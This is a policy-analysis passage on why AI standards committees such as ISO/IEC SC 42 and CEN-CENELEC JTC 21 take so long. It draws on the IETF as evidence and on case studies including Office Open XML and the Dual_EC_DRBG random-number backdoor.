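Their remedy for long deadlocks is a neutral participant who doesn't know which proposal is better but can end the contest by choosing at random. For many common distributions of quality, the neutral participant should wait until the weakest proposals have dropped out before choosing. If the groups expect the random choice at the best moment, they behave as they would have without it, because a group with a weak proposal would rather concede than risk winning with it. A later date only adds delay, because groups stop conceding for a while before it.

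This participant could be a government agency that waits for industry until a set date and then decides. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can similarly adopt common specifications when standards are missing, although it would use its own judgement instead of a coin. Neutral committee members with the deciding votes could also play this role. In SC 42 these might be countries without large AI companies, though a large enough minority could still block a draft.

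The 36-month limit that ISO and IEC introduced in October 2026 works differently, because the central office cancels a late project without choosing a draft. Farrell and Simcoe point out that the threat of ending without a standard is weak if members can start again. If committees can propose cancelled projects again, the new limit may put less pressure on them than it seems to.

In the model, settling a deadlock by coin toss gives a group more reason to improve its proposal than a war of attrition does, because the winner collects the benefit sooner. But a committee that openly tossed coins could attract poor proposals.

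### Commercial conflict at the Internet Engineering Task Force

The best statistical evidence comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. It archives its drafts and emails publicly, so researchers can see who took part and how long each text took. Anyone can submit a draft, and the chair of a working group decides when there is "rough consensus", without a vote by countries.

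*Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2010, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2012) studied 2,601 drafts that IETF working groups received between 1993 and 2003. In those years the internet changed from a research network into a business, and the share of IETF participants from the private sector rose from about 50% to over 80%.

Simcoe measured commercial interest with a "suit-to-beard ratio", the percentage of email domains on a working group's mailing list that ended in .com or .net. But groups with many companies might also work on harder subjects, which would slow them down too. Simcoe therefore compared standards with documents that the IETF publishes without endorsing, such as advice on how to use a standard. The same groups write both, and both go through the same publication process, but companies have less reason to fight over a document that nobody has to follow.

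Standards took an average of 774 days from first draft to last revision, compared with 595 days for unendorsed documents. Each extra percentage point of company participation added 7.8 days to the time for standards, relative to unendorsed documents, so the 30-point rise over the period added nearly eight months. The estimate ranged from 4.2 to 12.3 days per point, depending on the statistical method.

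Some of the more detailed results also fit an explanation based on conflict:

- The effect was largest for standards on applications and data transport, where companies were inventing new products. It was close to zero for some of the more settled parts of the network.
- Having an author from a university or non-profit widened the gap between standards and unendorsed documents by about five months. Simcoe's explanation is that such authors have less to offer in a compromise. The difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant in comparisons within the same working group.
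- The number of patents held by participants had little clear effect, but this was a noisy measure, because few of a company's patents matter to any one standard.

Simcoe explains these delays with a different model from the war of attrition. In his model, groups can offer concessions, and the technology improves while they talk, so some delay is worthwhile. The delay becomes excessive only when winning is valuable and groups lose a lot by making concessions. The IETF data can't distinguish the two models, since more conflict means more delay in both.

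In the same data, conflict explains only part of the time taken. Unendorsed documents, which gave committees little to fight over, still took more than three quarters as long as standards. They also slowed down by 31 days a year, compared with 49 for standards, or roughly 60% as much. Part of the remaining difference may come from standards being more complex.

### Later counts, and the little there is on IEC

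The IETF has become slower since then. *Evaluation of a Sample of RFCs Produced in 2018* (Huitema, 2021) compared random samples of 20 documents from each of three years. *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment* (McQuistin, Karan and colleagues, 2021) used records of 5,707 documents published from 2001 to 2020. Both papers measured the time from first draft to publication.

| Source | Year of publication | Median, in days | Median, in months |
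|---|---|---|---|
| Huitema | 1998 | 365 | 12 |
| McQuistin and colleagues | 2001 | 469 | 15 |
| Huitema | 2008 | 1,081 | 36 |
| Huitema | 2018 | 1,221 | 40 |
| McQuistin and colleagues | 2020 | 1,170 | 38 |

Huitema warns that the samples are too small for precise statistics, but the larger count shows the same rise.

The recent IETF figures are close to SC 42's median of about 40 months, although they start from a written draft and SC 42's start from an approved project that may not have a text yet. Still, the IETF has no 12-week enquiry or final vote by countries, so its similar pace is further evidence that committees are slow for reasons other than ballots. In Huitema's 2018 sample, working groups took about 80% of the time, and review and editing took about 10% each.

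It is less clear why the IETF slowed down. McQuistin and colleagues found that the typical document had not become longer. Documents cited more earlier work and contained more requirements per page, but neither change correlated strongly with the time taken. People also exchanged more emails per document, which the researchers think may be part of the reason. More discussion could mean more conflict or more careful checking.

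Two of Huitema's cases show how hard it is to tell these apart from dates alone. TLS 1.3, a protocol that encrypts web connections, took 1,576 days. Its working group built and tested several versions of the software, researchers checked the design mathematically, and late trials turned up problems that needed more work. A 13-page document on how to keep a network running when a link fails took almost as long, 1,517 days. Participants called the adoption of that family of standards very contentious. The IETF did not endorse the document as a standard, and Simcoe treated such documents as free of conflict. If they do involve some conflict, Simcoe's method would understate the effect of conflict.

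Comparable studies of ISO, IEC or CEN are hard to find. The best figures are those Farrell and Simcoe took from IEC's annual reports. In the 1991 report, the average development time was 87 months, and in the 1999 report, 20% of standards had taken less than three years. These are different measures, so they don't show how much faster IEC had become. According to the 1994 report, which is more useful, IEC had cut the time for approval and publication by 60%, while drafting took about as long as before. The unchanged drafting time fits the war of attrition, in which holding more meetings doesn't make either side concede sooner, but it also fits the simpler explanation that technical texts are slow to write.

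### What the models predict for AI committees

In the basic war of attrition, a continuing deadlock has the same chance of ending in any month. If SC 42's whole development time worked this way, with a median of 40 months, about 38% of its documents would take less than 28 months. None of the eight well-dated ones did, even though the sample contains only finished documents, which should over-represent quick projects. Attrition could still explain the months beyond some long minimum that every text needs.

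Simcoe's comparison could also work for SC 42, with technical reports in place of the unendorsed documents, since the reports contain no requirements. Reports go through a shorter process after drafting, so a fair test would compare only the time before the first ballot on the text. The test would also need the names and employers of each working group's experts, which outsiders can look up for the IETF but not for SC 42.

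The EU's Digital Omnibus postponed most of the AI Act's high-risk rules, so companies now lose less by going without standards in 2026 and early 2027. If attrition explains much of JTC 21's delay, work on its remaining standards should slow down at first and speed up as December 2027 approaches. But in October 2025 JTC 21 also adopted special measures to work faster, and with only one postponement to study, nobody could cleanly separate the two effects.

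The ISO and IEC limits will provide better data. Projects registered in October 2026 must reach the enquiry stage by April 2029. If many arrive in the last few weeks, groups may have been holding out until the deadline forced them to settle, or busy experts may simply have finished late. A researcher would need to check whether the rush was greater among contested projects than uncontested ones.

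### Where the model fits badly

The war of attrition model assumes that each side already has a workable proposal, but on many AI subjects nobody does. Experts may agree that a company should test a chatbot for dangerous behaviour without knowing which tests would reveal it. They then have no rival answers to defend, and the committee spends its time finding out what works.

*Learning When to Quit* (Ganglmair, Simcoe and Tarantino, 2018) models IETF work as teams of authors learning over time whether their idea is good enough to publish. It estimates that 60% of proposals are publishable, but that only a third of those survive review. Learning is faster among experienced authors and for proposals that get more attention from the IETF community.

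The two models call for different remedies. If a committee is deadlocked over two good drafts, choosing either one saves time. More experiments or reviewers would do little, because the members already understand both drafts and want their own to win. If nobody knows whether either draft works, more experiments or reviewers would help, while choosing arbitrarily could give companies a standard test that misses the danger it should detect.

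The model also assumes that everyone prefers some standard to none. A company that expects a standard to raise its costs gains from every month of delay and has no reason to concede. The formula G/(2c) then doesn't apply, and only a vote or an outside decision can end the wait. Some of those working on China's mandatory standard for AI agents objected that the technology was immature, and people who believe that may also hold out, because they think waiting is better for everyone.

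Compromise is also easier in many AI texts than in the model. A committee can turn a requirement into a recommendation or let each organisation choose from a list, as ISO/IEC 42001 does with its controls. Farrell and Simcoe describe similar compromises in older technical standards, such as the modem standard V.42, which ended a deadlock by including both rival protocols.

JTC 21 has less room for this, because a harmonised standard can't leave companies such choices. That reasoning implies that EN 18286 should have taken longer than ISO/IEC 42001, but it took half the time. The AI Act's list of required contents probably left the members less to disagree about.

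## What people inside the AI committees say causes delay

Development dates don't show whether a committee was deadlocked or didn't know what to write. People who sat in the meetings know more, but most of them benefit if a particular explanation is accepted. The best published accounts are about JTC 21, the European committee whose late standards were one reason parts of the AI Act were postponed.

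### Who gives which explanation

JTC 21's secretariat gave EU governments its reasons for the delay in September 2025, in slides circulated by the Council of the EU. It said that the standards were complex and the first of their kind, that consensus takes time, and that many of the experts had never drafted a standard. The secretariat manages the process, and none of these reasons concerns its own management.

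Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, writes as someone close to JTC 21. Smith's blog post *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* calls it the largest and most inclusive committee that anyone in the field has seen, and reports heated arguments over working methods, participation rules and governance. In the adamleonsmith newsletter, Smith adds that the standards bodies have limited resources and that the Commission wants standards on subjects with no established practice.

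In *Creating Competitive AI Act Standards*, Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, calls the standards work too slow and asks for another 24 months before the high-risk rules apply. Bitkom's members have to follow those rules, so late standards strengthen their case for a postponement. The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules by 12 to 16 months.

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, blames corporate influence, but its main complaint is that the standards will be weak, not that they are late. Its *Bias baked in* (2025), based on interviews with more than ten people in European AI standard-setting, describes civil society as outnumbered and underfunded.

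In a written reply to the group, the European Commission (2025) acknowledged that protecting fundamental rights through a product safety law might look like a new challenge for standards. The Commission wrote the request and set the deadlines, so it has a reason to stress the novelty of the subject rather than its own planning.

### The interview studies

The most detailed study is Mélanie Gornet's doctoral thesis, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (2025). Between April and October 2024, Gornet and Hélène Herman interviewed 16 JTC 21 experts from large and small companies, universities, consumer groups and public authorities. The interviews lasted from half an hour to three hours. Gornet also joined the French standards body and attended meetings of the working group on the main trustworthiness standard. Of the 218 people registered in that group, about three quarters came from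 private organisations, and 49 had registered through France.

The people interviewed for *A peek into European standards making for AI* (Gornet and Herman, 2024) broadly agreed that the procedures are hard to understand and that there are too few experts. But 16 people can't represent the whole committee, JTC 21, and the interviews ended before it missed its first deadline.

*European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) reports interviews with 23 organisations that develop AI, including the model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing. Companies expected about six months to implement the standards but needed at least twelve. The German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute carried out the study together, according to its summary, *Making digital regulation work*. Robert Kilian sits on the association's board and runs CertifAI, an AI testing company where Dominik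 Ebel also works. Linda Jäck works for the institute.

This study is better evidence on the effects of delay than on its causes, because the interviews were mainly about complying with the standards. Kilian and colleagues rely largely on earlier publications for the causes, and mention slow agreement on new projects, competition between global and sector-specific needs, and standards that depend on each other.

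### A late start

One of Gornet's interviewees believed JTC 21 had wasted a lot of time at the beginning. The committee began work on AI standards at the end of 2021, but received the first draft of the Commission's request only a year later. It first proposed technical standards for evaluating AI systems, and then the scope shifted towards the AI Act. The same person recalled that it took two years to write two paragraphs proposing the trustworthiness standard.

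The dates support this account. The Commission sent the final request 13 months before the AI Act was adopted. The project for the risk management standard began nearly 11 months after the request, and the project for EN 18286, the quality management standard, began 16 to 17 months after it. But the unfinished law can't explain later delays, such as the 25 months the risk standard then took to reach its enquiry.

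Late alignment with ISO added to the delay. In a 2024 presentation on how to write standards in two years instead of the usual three to five, CEN-CENELEC's first answer was to adopt or adapt ISO/IEC texts. Many JTC 21 experts favoured this, and one interviewee estimated that about 80% of them also worked in SC 42. Others wanted European texts because the international ones had not been written for the AI Act. The Commission's Joint Research Centre made a similar objection in 2024.

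Settling this late delayed work on the quality management standard. The project for EN 18286 began only after the AI Office had found ISO/IEC 42001 inadequate in May 2024. A draft of the ISO/IEC standard had been public since November 2022, so the Commission and JTC 21 could have found the main mismatches before the request went out. Some details would still have had to wait for the final law.

### Unsettled science

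*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) gives the fullest version of the scientific explanation for delay. A useful test standard has to let two independent laboratories check the same product and get similar results. An AI model can give different answers to the same question, its performance can fall when the data changes slightly, and its developer may update it after the test. Acceptable error also depends on use, since a miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation could be dangerous in medical diagnosis.

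If this explanation is right, standards about company procedures should move faster than standards about measuring AI, and they do. EN 18286 reached the enquiry stage in about a year, while JTC 21's standards for accuracy and robustness and SC 42's specification on verification and validation were still unfinished in mid-2026.

Unsettled science seems to slow committees mainly when members have to agree on which test is good enough. China's TC260 set pass marks for chatbots within months, partly because its regulator had already decided the policy. That speed doesn't show that TC260 chose the right tests.

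Fundamental rights raise a further difficulty. Some of Gornet's interviewees with an IT background thought that ethics could not be standardised, and a legal expert argued that only democratically adopted laws should define rights. IT experts also had little experience writing harmonised standards, because earlier digital laws such as the EU's data protection regulation had not used them. Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues add in *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) that ISO/IEC and CEN-CENELEC guidelines normally keep legal compliance out of standards, apart from the annex that links a harmonised standard to the law. This probably made the first drafts harder to write, but there are no dates to separate its effect from that of the unfinished law.

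### Many members, few writers

Insiders complain that JTC 21 is too big but has too few active members. Hundreds of experts are registered, but one of Gornet's interviewees estimated that only about 15 were active across all the working groups. Many of the others follow the work for their employers and rarely speak.

Active members have heavy workloads. One spent 300 hours a year on a single group, and another had up to 11 hours of meetings a week across JTC 21 and SC 42, sometimes attending two at once on separate computers. Companies usually pay their experts for this time, but academics often do the work on top of their jobs. It does little for their university careers because standards don't name their authors. *Generative AI and international standardization* also notes that participants without a company behind them may struggle to cover travel costs.

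The dates don't show that size alone causes delay. JTC 21 is also large, with over 300 experts, yet it finished EN 18286 in half the time that SC 42, with more than 800, took over ISO/IEC 42001. Size may still contribute to delay through turnover. An interviewee described newcomers who reopened questions the group had already settled, which fits the secretariat's remark about inexperienced experts.

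There is some evidence of a labour shortage. SC 42's explainability specification ran late partly because its experts were slow to write up changes they had already agreed. One of Gornet's interviewees had also given up international work to concentrate on the AI Act. If many others did the same, SC 42 would probably have slowed down. Its annual output did fall from 12 documents to eight in the year to September 2025, but one year's drop is weak evidence. Another interviewee thought some members were using the lack of resources as an excuse.

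### Working methods and stalling

An older dispute, over the structure of the standards, is a more likely cause of the missed deadlines than the arguments over working methods that Smith describes. If those arguments mainly concerned the acceleration measures of October 2025, they came too late to explain the delay, because JTC 21 had already missed both deadlines. JTC 21 had decided to cover all ten subjects of the request in one umbrella standard, the trustworthiness framework, so that small companies would not have to read dozens of documents. According to one interviewee, industry opposed the idea at first and the Commission helped to save it. The committee later decided to split the framework into more and more parts, which supports the claim that members struggled to agree on the structure.

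Several interviewees accused large companies of stalling. One said that when he or she presented a proposal, seven people registered in different countries objected within ten seconds, and all seven worked for the same company. Another said a member could spend three hours on one paragraph until the other experts gave up. The suspected motive is that a company that dislikes regulation may prefer to have no standard, since most AI products, unlike telephones, work without a common one.

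Industry interviewees replied that companies bring expertise and resources that nobody else has, and some people outside industry agreed. One interviewee instead blamed civil society groups for making consensus harder to reach.

The claim that companies stalled the work is unproven. It has some support, since more than one person reported coordinated objections, but the accusers were competing with these companies for influence. Outsiders can't check the claim because experts don't have to disclose their employer at European meetings and some companies hire consultants to represent them. The transparency the European Ombudsman has asked for would help most if it led to published lists of participants and their employers.

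### Is AI unusually slow?

Smith's newsletter describes the AI delay as part of a longer pattern of late harmonised standards. Its most extreme example is the revision of EN 197-1, the European cement standard, which has been going on for more than a decade. Cement is much more familiar than AI, so mature science does not guarantee a quick standard. But companies could use the earlier edition during the revision, so the delay is weak evidence of how long a new standard should take.

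Standards written for two cybersecurity laws offer closer comparisons. EN 18031 covers the security of internet-connected radio equipment, such as smart watches and baby monitors. The Cyber Resilience Act applies to a much wider range of digital products. Its first standard, which sets general principles for managing security over a product's life, appeared on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

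| Standard | Request | Published | Months from request | Months from request or final law, whichever came later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18031, radio equipment | August 2022 | August 2024 | 24 | 24 |
| First Cyber Resilience Act standard | February 2025 | November 2026 | 21 | 21 |
| EN 18286, AI quality management | May 2023 | July 2026 | 38 | 25 |

In both cybersecurity cases, the Commission made its request after the law was final. Measured from the date the law became final, EN 18286 took about as long as the others, so its apparent slowness is mostly due to the Commission's early request. However, the comparison favours JTC 21 because it uses the committee's only finished harmonised standard. The AI risk management standard was still unfinished in November 2026, 29 months after the AI Act became final. The Cyber Resilience Act also has more than 30 standards still to come.

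Before it postponed the AI Act, the EU had already moved the start of the radio equipment rules from August 2024 to August 2025 to give the standards bodies more time to finish EN 18031. The standard gained legal effect in January 2025, about 30 months after the request, and Smith notes that until then nearly all manufacturers had to plan for an expensive outside assessment.

### The case that the deadline was the problem

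The Commission originally gave JTC 21 a deadline of 23 months. Kilian and colleagues cite a 2017 CEN document that puts the median time from request to finished standard at 28.5 months. CEN-CENELEC's presentation gave three to five years as normal. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports an average of six years for European standards, which the Commission wants to cut to four. The three figures are probably measured from different starting events, but all are longer than the original deadline.

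EN 18286 took over nine months longer than the CEN median, but that was still near the short end of the three-to-five-year range and well under six years. The claim that JTC 21 worked at normal speed is therefore reasonable for this standard. The risk standard had taken more than 41 months by November 2026, so it can meet only the longer benchmarks.

The standards bodies share responsibility for the deadline because they accepted it. In May 2024, Hilding and Fischer (2024), in *European AI standardization and the AI Act*, still told an audience to expect the standards in early 2025, although the project for EN 18286 had not started. Kim Skov Hilding was later listed as JTC 21's secretary. But if the standards bodies had refused the deadline, the Commission could have written common specifications instead, so their acceptance is weak evidence that they thought the date was realistic.

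One of Gornet's interviewees thought that JTC 21's unrealistic deadline made it work much faster than committees in other fields, while another warned that rushed experts would write worse standards.

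## Whether faster procedures get less scrutiny

Rushed experts may write worse standards, as one of Gornet's interviewees feared, but outsiders can still catch the mistakes if the draft gets enough scrutiny, meaning checks by people outside the drafting group. An observer can count five parts of it:

- Days of open comment: how long outsiders have the full draft, which means little without knowing how long the draft is.
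- Comments received and resolved: how many objections people send, and how many the committee answers before publication.
- Independent votes: how many times people who did not write the text can reject it.
- Range of participants: which countries and kinds of organisation take part, and who pays their experts.
- Later defects: corrections after publication, or a regulator's refusal to accept the standard.

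Faster documents get less scrutiny by the simplest measure, the length of the comment period. TC260 allowed 14 days for comments on its first text for generative AI services and NIST allowed 34 on AI 600-1, while countries had 84 days to review the draft of EN 18286. Other measures are harder to interpret. A large number of comments can mean careful readers or a bad draft, and a standard may have no known defects because few people use it.

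### The October 2025 package

CEN and CENELEC changed JTC 21's procedure partway through its work. Their technical boards, which oversee all their standards projects, met from 14 to 16 October 2025 and aimed to have the AI standards available by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC described two exceptional measures:

- A small drafting group of experts who were already active would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive them "for information and final comments".
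- If the enquiry on a draft ended in a positive vote, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without a formal vote. JTC 21 would deal with the enquiry comments in the next version.

Two weeks earlier, the boards had also paused new projects outside the Commission's request, according to ETUC. This freed experts' time without removing any checks on the requested standards.

The drafting group probably changed less than it seems. If only about 15 people did most of JTC 21's work, as one of Gornet's interviewees estimated, a small group was already writing the drafts. But the other members could previously contest the wording until the working group agreed, and after the change they could only comment on a nearly finished text.

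Publishing straight after the enquiry is the bigger change. ISO allows a similar shortcut only for drafts that need no technical changes, but under the October measure, CEN and CENELEC could publish a draft even if the comments showed that it needed changes.

Suppose a draft on bias tells companies to compare error rates only for groups with at least 100 people in the test data. At the enquiry, a disability organisation points out that most companies would then never check results for blind applicants. On the normal route, the working group can correct the test before any company uses it, but on the short route, companies would use the flawed test until a second edition came out. Even if JTC 21 had the new text ready on the day it published the first edition, the second would take almost a year to get from enquiry to citation if it moved as fast as EN 18286.

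The measure also changes the choice countries face when they vote. A country that likes most of a draft normally votes in favour and sends comments. If those comments can't affect the first edition, a country with a serious objection has to vote against the whole text. This could make drafts harder to approve at the enquiry stage, but it could also lead countries to accept flaws they know about because companies are waiting for the standard.

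### The objections and the reply

Leaders of several JTC 21 projects wrote to CEN and CENELEC asking them to restore the normal process. They argued that giving drafts to handpicked experts broke the bodies' internal rules and the core principles of standardisation, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025). MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025) reports that the two bodies replied the same day, calling the decision "exceptional" and saying it was meant to deliver the standards on time.

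The project leaders were not neutral, because they stood to lose control of their drafts, but they knew the texts better than the boards did. Their claim about the rules is harder to assess. *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a summary by the law firm CMS, describes the bodies as relying on existing rules to shorten the procedure. It adds that the affected drafts dealt with trustworthiness, datasets and bias, on which the committee was struggling to agree. Outside commenters are also most likely to find problems in drafts on these subjects.

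At JTC 21's meeting in Copenhagen in November, Commission representatives supported the boards' measures and blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise, ETUC reported. By then, the chair of JTC 21 had drawn up a plan meant to carry out the measures while taking the experts' concerns into account.

The change seems to have been milder in practice than announced. In December 2025 the committee was launching internal ballots on both parts of the trustworthiness standard, so its members could vote on the drafts before any public enquiry. Working groups now had strict time limits for settling comments. To save time, the risk management group had also set aside contributions towards a catalogue of risks, which it planned to take up in a separate project in 2026. This narrowed the scope of the work without changing the checks on the remaining text.

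None of the six drafts had become a published standard by October 2026, so the short route has not yet put an uncorrected text into use. It has not produced a standard quickly either.

### EN 18286 kept its formal vote

The draft of EN 18286 went out for enquiry two weeks after the boards' decision, so CEN and CENELEC could have published it without a formal vote. The CEN-CENELEC catalogue shows that they held one anyway. Lumenova AI (2025), a compliance company's blog post that the company later updated, also describes a revised text that went through formal approval. This means that the working group changed the draft after the enquiry instead of leaving the comments for a second edition.

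The standard went through these checks:

| Check | Date |
|---|---|
| Internal committee ballot | Probably June 2025 |
| Unanimous agreement in the working group | 14 October 2025 |
| Public enquiry and vote by countries | 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 |
| Working group settles the comments | From January 2026 |
| Formal vote closes | 11 June 2026 |
| Commission accepts and cites it | 14 October 2026 |

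CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act* gives the June ballot date. It also reports a substantial number of comments on two drafts, which seem to be those on quality and risk management. According to adamleonsmith, 17 partner and liaison organisations could comment during the enquiry, as well as the countries. The standard has done well so far on the last measure, later defects, since the Commission did not reject it.

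German commenters may have had less influence than the table suggests. The German and English edition of CEN-CENELEC's draft came out on 20 February 2026, and the German public could comment until 20 April. The European enquiry had closed in January. If the formal vote lasted the usual eight weeks, it opened on about 16 April, four days before the German deadline. Late German comments could still have affected Germany's vote, but they could hardly have changed the wording. Counting the days of comment in each country would therefore overstate the scrutiny the standard received.

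For EN 18286, settling the comments and holding the formal vote took 20 weeks of the nearly 41 months from the Commission's request to citation. The short route could therefore have cut the wait by at most about a tenth, and it would have skipped the only stage at which outsiders' comments change the text.

### Who sits on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 about how the Commission oversees JTC 21. The group wanted the Commission to make the experts' employers public, have consultants name their clients, and publish the minutes and working documents. It also argued that large companies dominated the committee.

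Three counts of the membership exist, and they disagree:

| Count | Who was counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate Europe Observatory | A sample of about 144 representatives | 16% from academia, 9% from civil society |
| JTC 21 questionnaire, March 2025 | Participants who answered | Over half from civil society, public authorities and academia, or independent |
| Gornet | 218 people registered in one working group | About three quarters from private organisations |

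The campaign group's figures come from a summary on another website, *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*. The questionnaire result comes from the European Commission's February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman.

Gornet's count is the most reliable because it starts from a registration list, but it covers only one group. The questionnaire's results depend on who chose to answer, and "independent" could include consultants who work for companies. The Commission has no figures of its own. It told the Ombudsman that the committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them.

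The Commission also argued that companies should take part actively, since they have the technical knowledge and will use the standards. This is a fair point, but it does not address the request for names, because a reader can accept that a chatbot company should help write a testing standard and still want to know whether it did.

Countries are unevenly represented too. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the Copenhagen meeting, although CEN and CENELEC have members in 34. The other countries can still vote, but they have to rely on written documents.

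Organisations representing consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment have a recognised place in the European standards system and receive some EU funding. The consumer body ANEC gets an average of about €1.37 million a year and the trade union body ETUC about €366,000, for all their standards work, not only AI. Both are active in JTC 21, where ETUC leads the group on inclusiveness. The small-business organisation SBS runs the working group that wrote EN 18286. The environmental body ECOS mostly follows the work without taking an active part.

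### The Commission as a reviewer

If enquiry comments are not addressed until the second edition, the Commission becomes the main outside check on the first. Its reply to the Ombudsman describes how that check works.

Seven officials follow JTC 21 as observers. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft harmonised standard for the AI Act, using a checklist that CEN-CENELEC and the Commission had agreed. The checklist covers, for example, whether the text leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether a test gives the same result when repeated. The officials found problems with how detailed the requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each should cover.

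This review happens early enough to change a draft, which is an advantage over a formal vote, but it is narrow. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it checks whether a standard fits the law and, if it does, has no power to interfere with the technical substance. An official can notice that a bias test is too vague to repeat, but the disability organisation in the earlier example is more likely to notice that the test leaves out blind applicants.

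A regulator's check can catch faults that a committee and its voters have let through. When the EU cited EN 18031, the radio equipment standard, it attached restrictions. For example, a product that lets its user choose not to set a password gets no presumption of conformity under the standard's password rules. The Commission's final check was useful even though the standard had gone through the usual European process without a shortcut.

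### The Ombudsman's decision

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025 and sent the Commission 13 questions. One concerned the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how they produce it. In her opening letter, Anjinho wrote that this was hard to reconcile with rulings of the EU's Court of Justice that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the Commission must monitor the work on them in detail.

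The Commission accepted the duty to monitor but argued that the right of access to EU law does not extend to drafts, minutes or lists of members, because a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited in the *Official Journal*. It also said that publishing preparatory texts would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose members sell standards. It rejected the campaigners' idea of copying the rules for its own expert groups, because members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and no company that sells AI systems could do so.

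The argument about conflicts of interest is strong, but a list of employers would not exclude anyone. The argument about timing is awkward because it would give the public the right to see how a text came about only once the text had legal force.

By April 2026 the European Ombudsman considered the Commission's monitoring and its efforts on inclusiveness much clearer. The Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* named transparency as the main open issue. The Court had ruled on access to finished standards but had not decided whether the public interest could also require disclosure of agendas, minutes and participants.

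In its decision of 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman made no finding of maladministration by the Commission (European Ombudsman, 2026). Two days later it announced that it had asked the Commission for more transparency around the standards' development, a request that is not binding. The decision doesn't settle whether companies dominate JTC 21, because the data needed to test that are still not public.

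### Office Open XML: 6,000 pages on a fast track

No AI standard has yet gone through a fast procedure under heavy opposition, but Office Open XML, the format behind Microsoft's .docx and .xlsx files, has. Ecma International, an industry standards association, adopted it in 2006 and sent it to JTC 1 under the fast-track procedure of the time. That procedure let an outside organisation's finished standard skip the working and committee drafts and go directly to a five-month vote by countries. A rival format, OpenDocument, was already an ISO/IEC standard.

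| Step | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ecma submits the text | December 2006 | About 6,000 pages |
| Countries vote | April to September 2007 | Rejected, with more than 3,500 comments |
| Ecma proposes answers | January 2008 | 1,027 responses |
| Meeting to resolve comments | 25 to 29 February 2008 | Five days in Geneva |
| Countries may change their votes | Until 29 March 2008 | Approved |
| Four countries appeal | By June 2008 | ISO and IEC reject the appeals in August |
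| Publication | November 2008 | ISO/IEC 29500 |

Five months is a long comment period for an AI standard, but reading the whole text in that time meant covering about 40 pages a day. The draft of EN 18286 had about 55 pages and was open for comment for 84 days, so a reader had to cover less than one page a day.

The first vote worked as a check. The text won 53% of the participating members' votes but needed two-thirds, and 26% of all votes were against it, above the 25% limit. Ecma therefore had to answer about 3,500 comments. Many were duplicates, so it needed only 1,027 responses.

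The meeting in Geneva was a much weaker check. Working eight hours a day without a break, the delegates would have had a little over two minutes for each response. They discussed a minority of the responses and settled most of the rest in a single written vote. Countries then had 30 days to reconsider their votes, without a complete edited version of the new text to read. In the second count, 75% were in favour and 14% against.

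Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed, mainly over how the process had worked. The appeals went no further because too few members of the ISO and IEC boards supported them.

The case also shows that a count of participants can overstate how broad participation was. Several countries became participating members shortly before the 2007 vote, which gave their votes more weight. Sweden's standards body cancelled its own vote because a member had voted more than once. Microsoft admitted that an employee had offered marketing support to Swedish business partners that joined the national committee and voted in favour.

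After publication, the committee issued corrections and then new editions in 2011 and 2012. The 2008 text had a "strict" version and a "transitional" one, which kept older features so that existing files would still work. Office 2010 could save files only in the transitional version, and Microsoft added the strict one in Office 2013. The strict version, the cleaner one that reviewers had wanted, therefore had little practical effect for years.

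It is uncertain how much of this the fast track caused. Microsoft and the supporters of OpenDocument would have fought whichever route was used, and Ecma was describing software that already existed, which left little room to change the design. But a normal committee stage would have brought out many of the comments before the vote, in several rounds instead of one week.

OpenDocument suggests that a standard can pass without opposition and still have gaps. It went through another of JTC 1's fast procedures in 2006 with no votes against. Its first version did not fully define spreadsheet formulas, so two programs could both follow the standard and interpret the same formula differently. Few people had a commercial reason to look for that gap, whereas Office Open XML had determined opponents who read it closely.

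### Dual_EC_DRBG: a back door that passed normal review

Slow, ordinary procedures can also let serious faults through. Dual_EC_DRBG is a method for generating random numbers, which encryption software needs to make secret keys. ISO and IEC included it in a standard in 2005, and NIST added it to its guidance in June 2006 after releasing a public draft. An American standards committee had also worked on it for years. The National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects American communications and spies on foreign ones, had promoted it.

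The method uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, which the standard prints for everyone to see. Starting with a secret number s, it does this in each round:

1. It multiplies Q by s and outputs most of the digits of the result.
2. It multiplies P by s and turns the result into the next secret number.

An outsider can't work out the next secret number from an output without knowing how P and Q are related. But someone who chose the points so that P = d × Q, and kept d private, can take one output and try the roughly 65,000 possibilities for its missing digits until they find the point s × Q. Multiplying that point by d gives d × s × Q, which equals s × P and yields the next secret number. From that, they can compute every later output, including the keys that other people's software is about to create.

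Nobody could have found this fault, if there was one, by testing the output or reading the text more slowly, because it would have been in how someone picked the points. Reviewers would have had to ask for proof that the choice was random. Some people involved in the work knew about the risk, but the standard kept the points without such proof. Cryptographers also reported before publication that the output was measurably less random than it should be, and NIST published the standard anyway.

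| Event | Date | Months since NIST published it |
|---|---|---|
| Two Microsoft researchers show how a back door would work | August 2007 | 14 |
| Press reports on leaked NSA documents; NIST advises against using it | September 2013 | 87 |
| NIST removes it from a new draft | April 2014 | 94 |
| Revised guidance takes effect without it | June 2015 | 108 |

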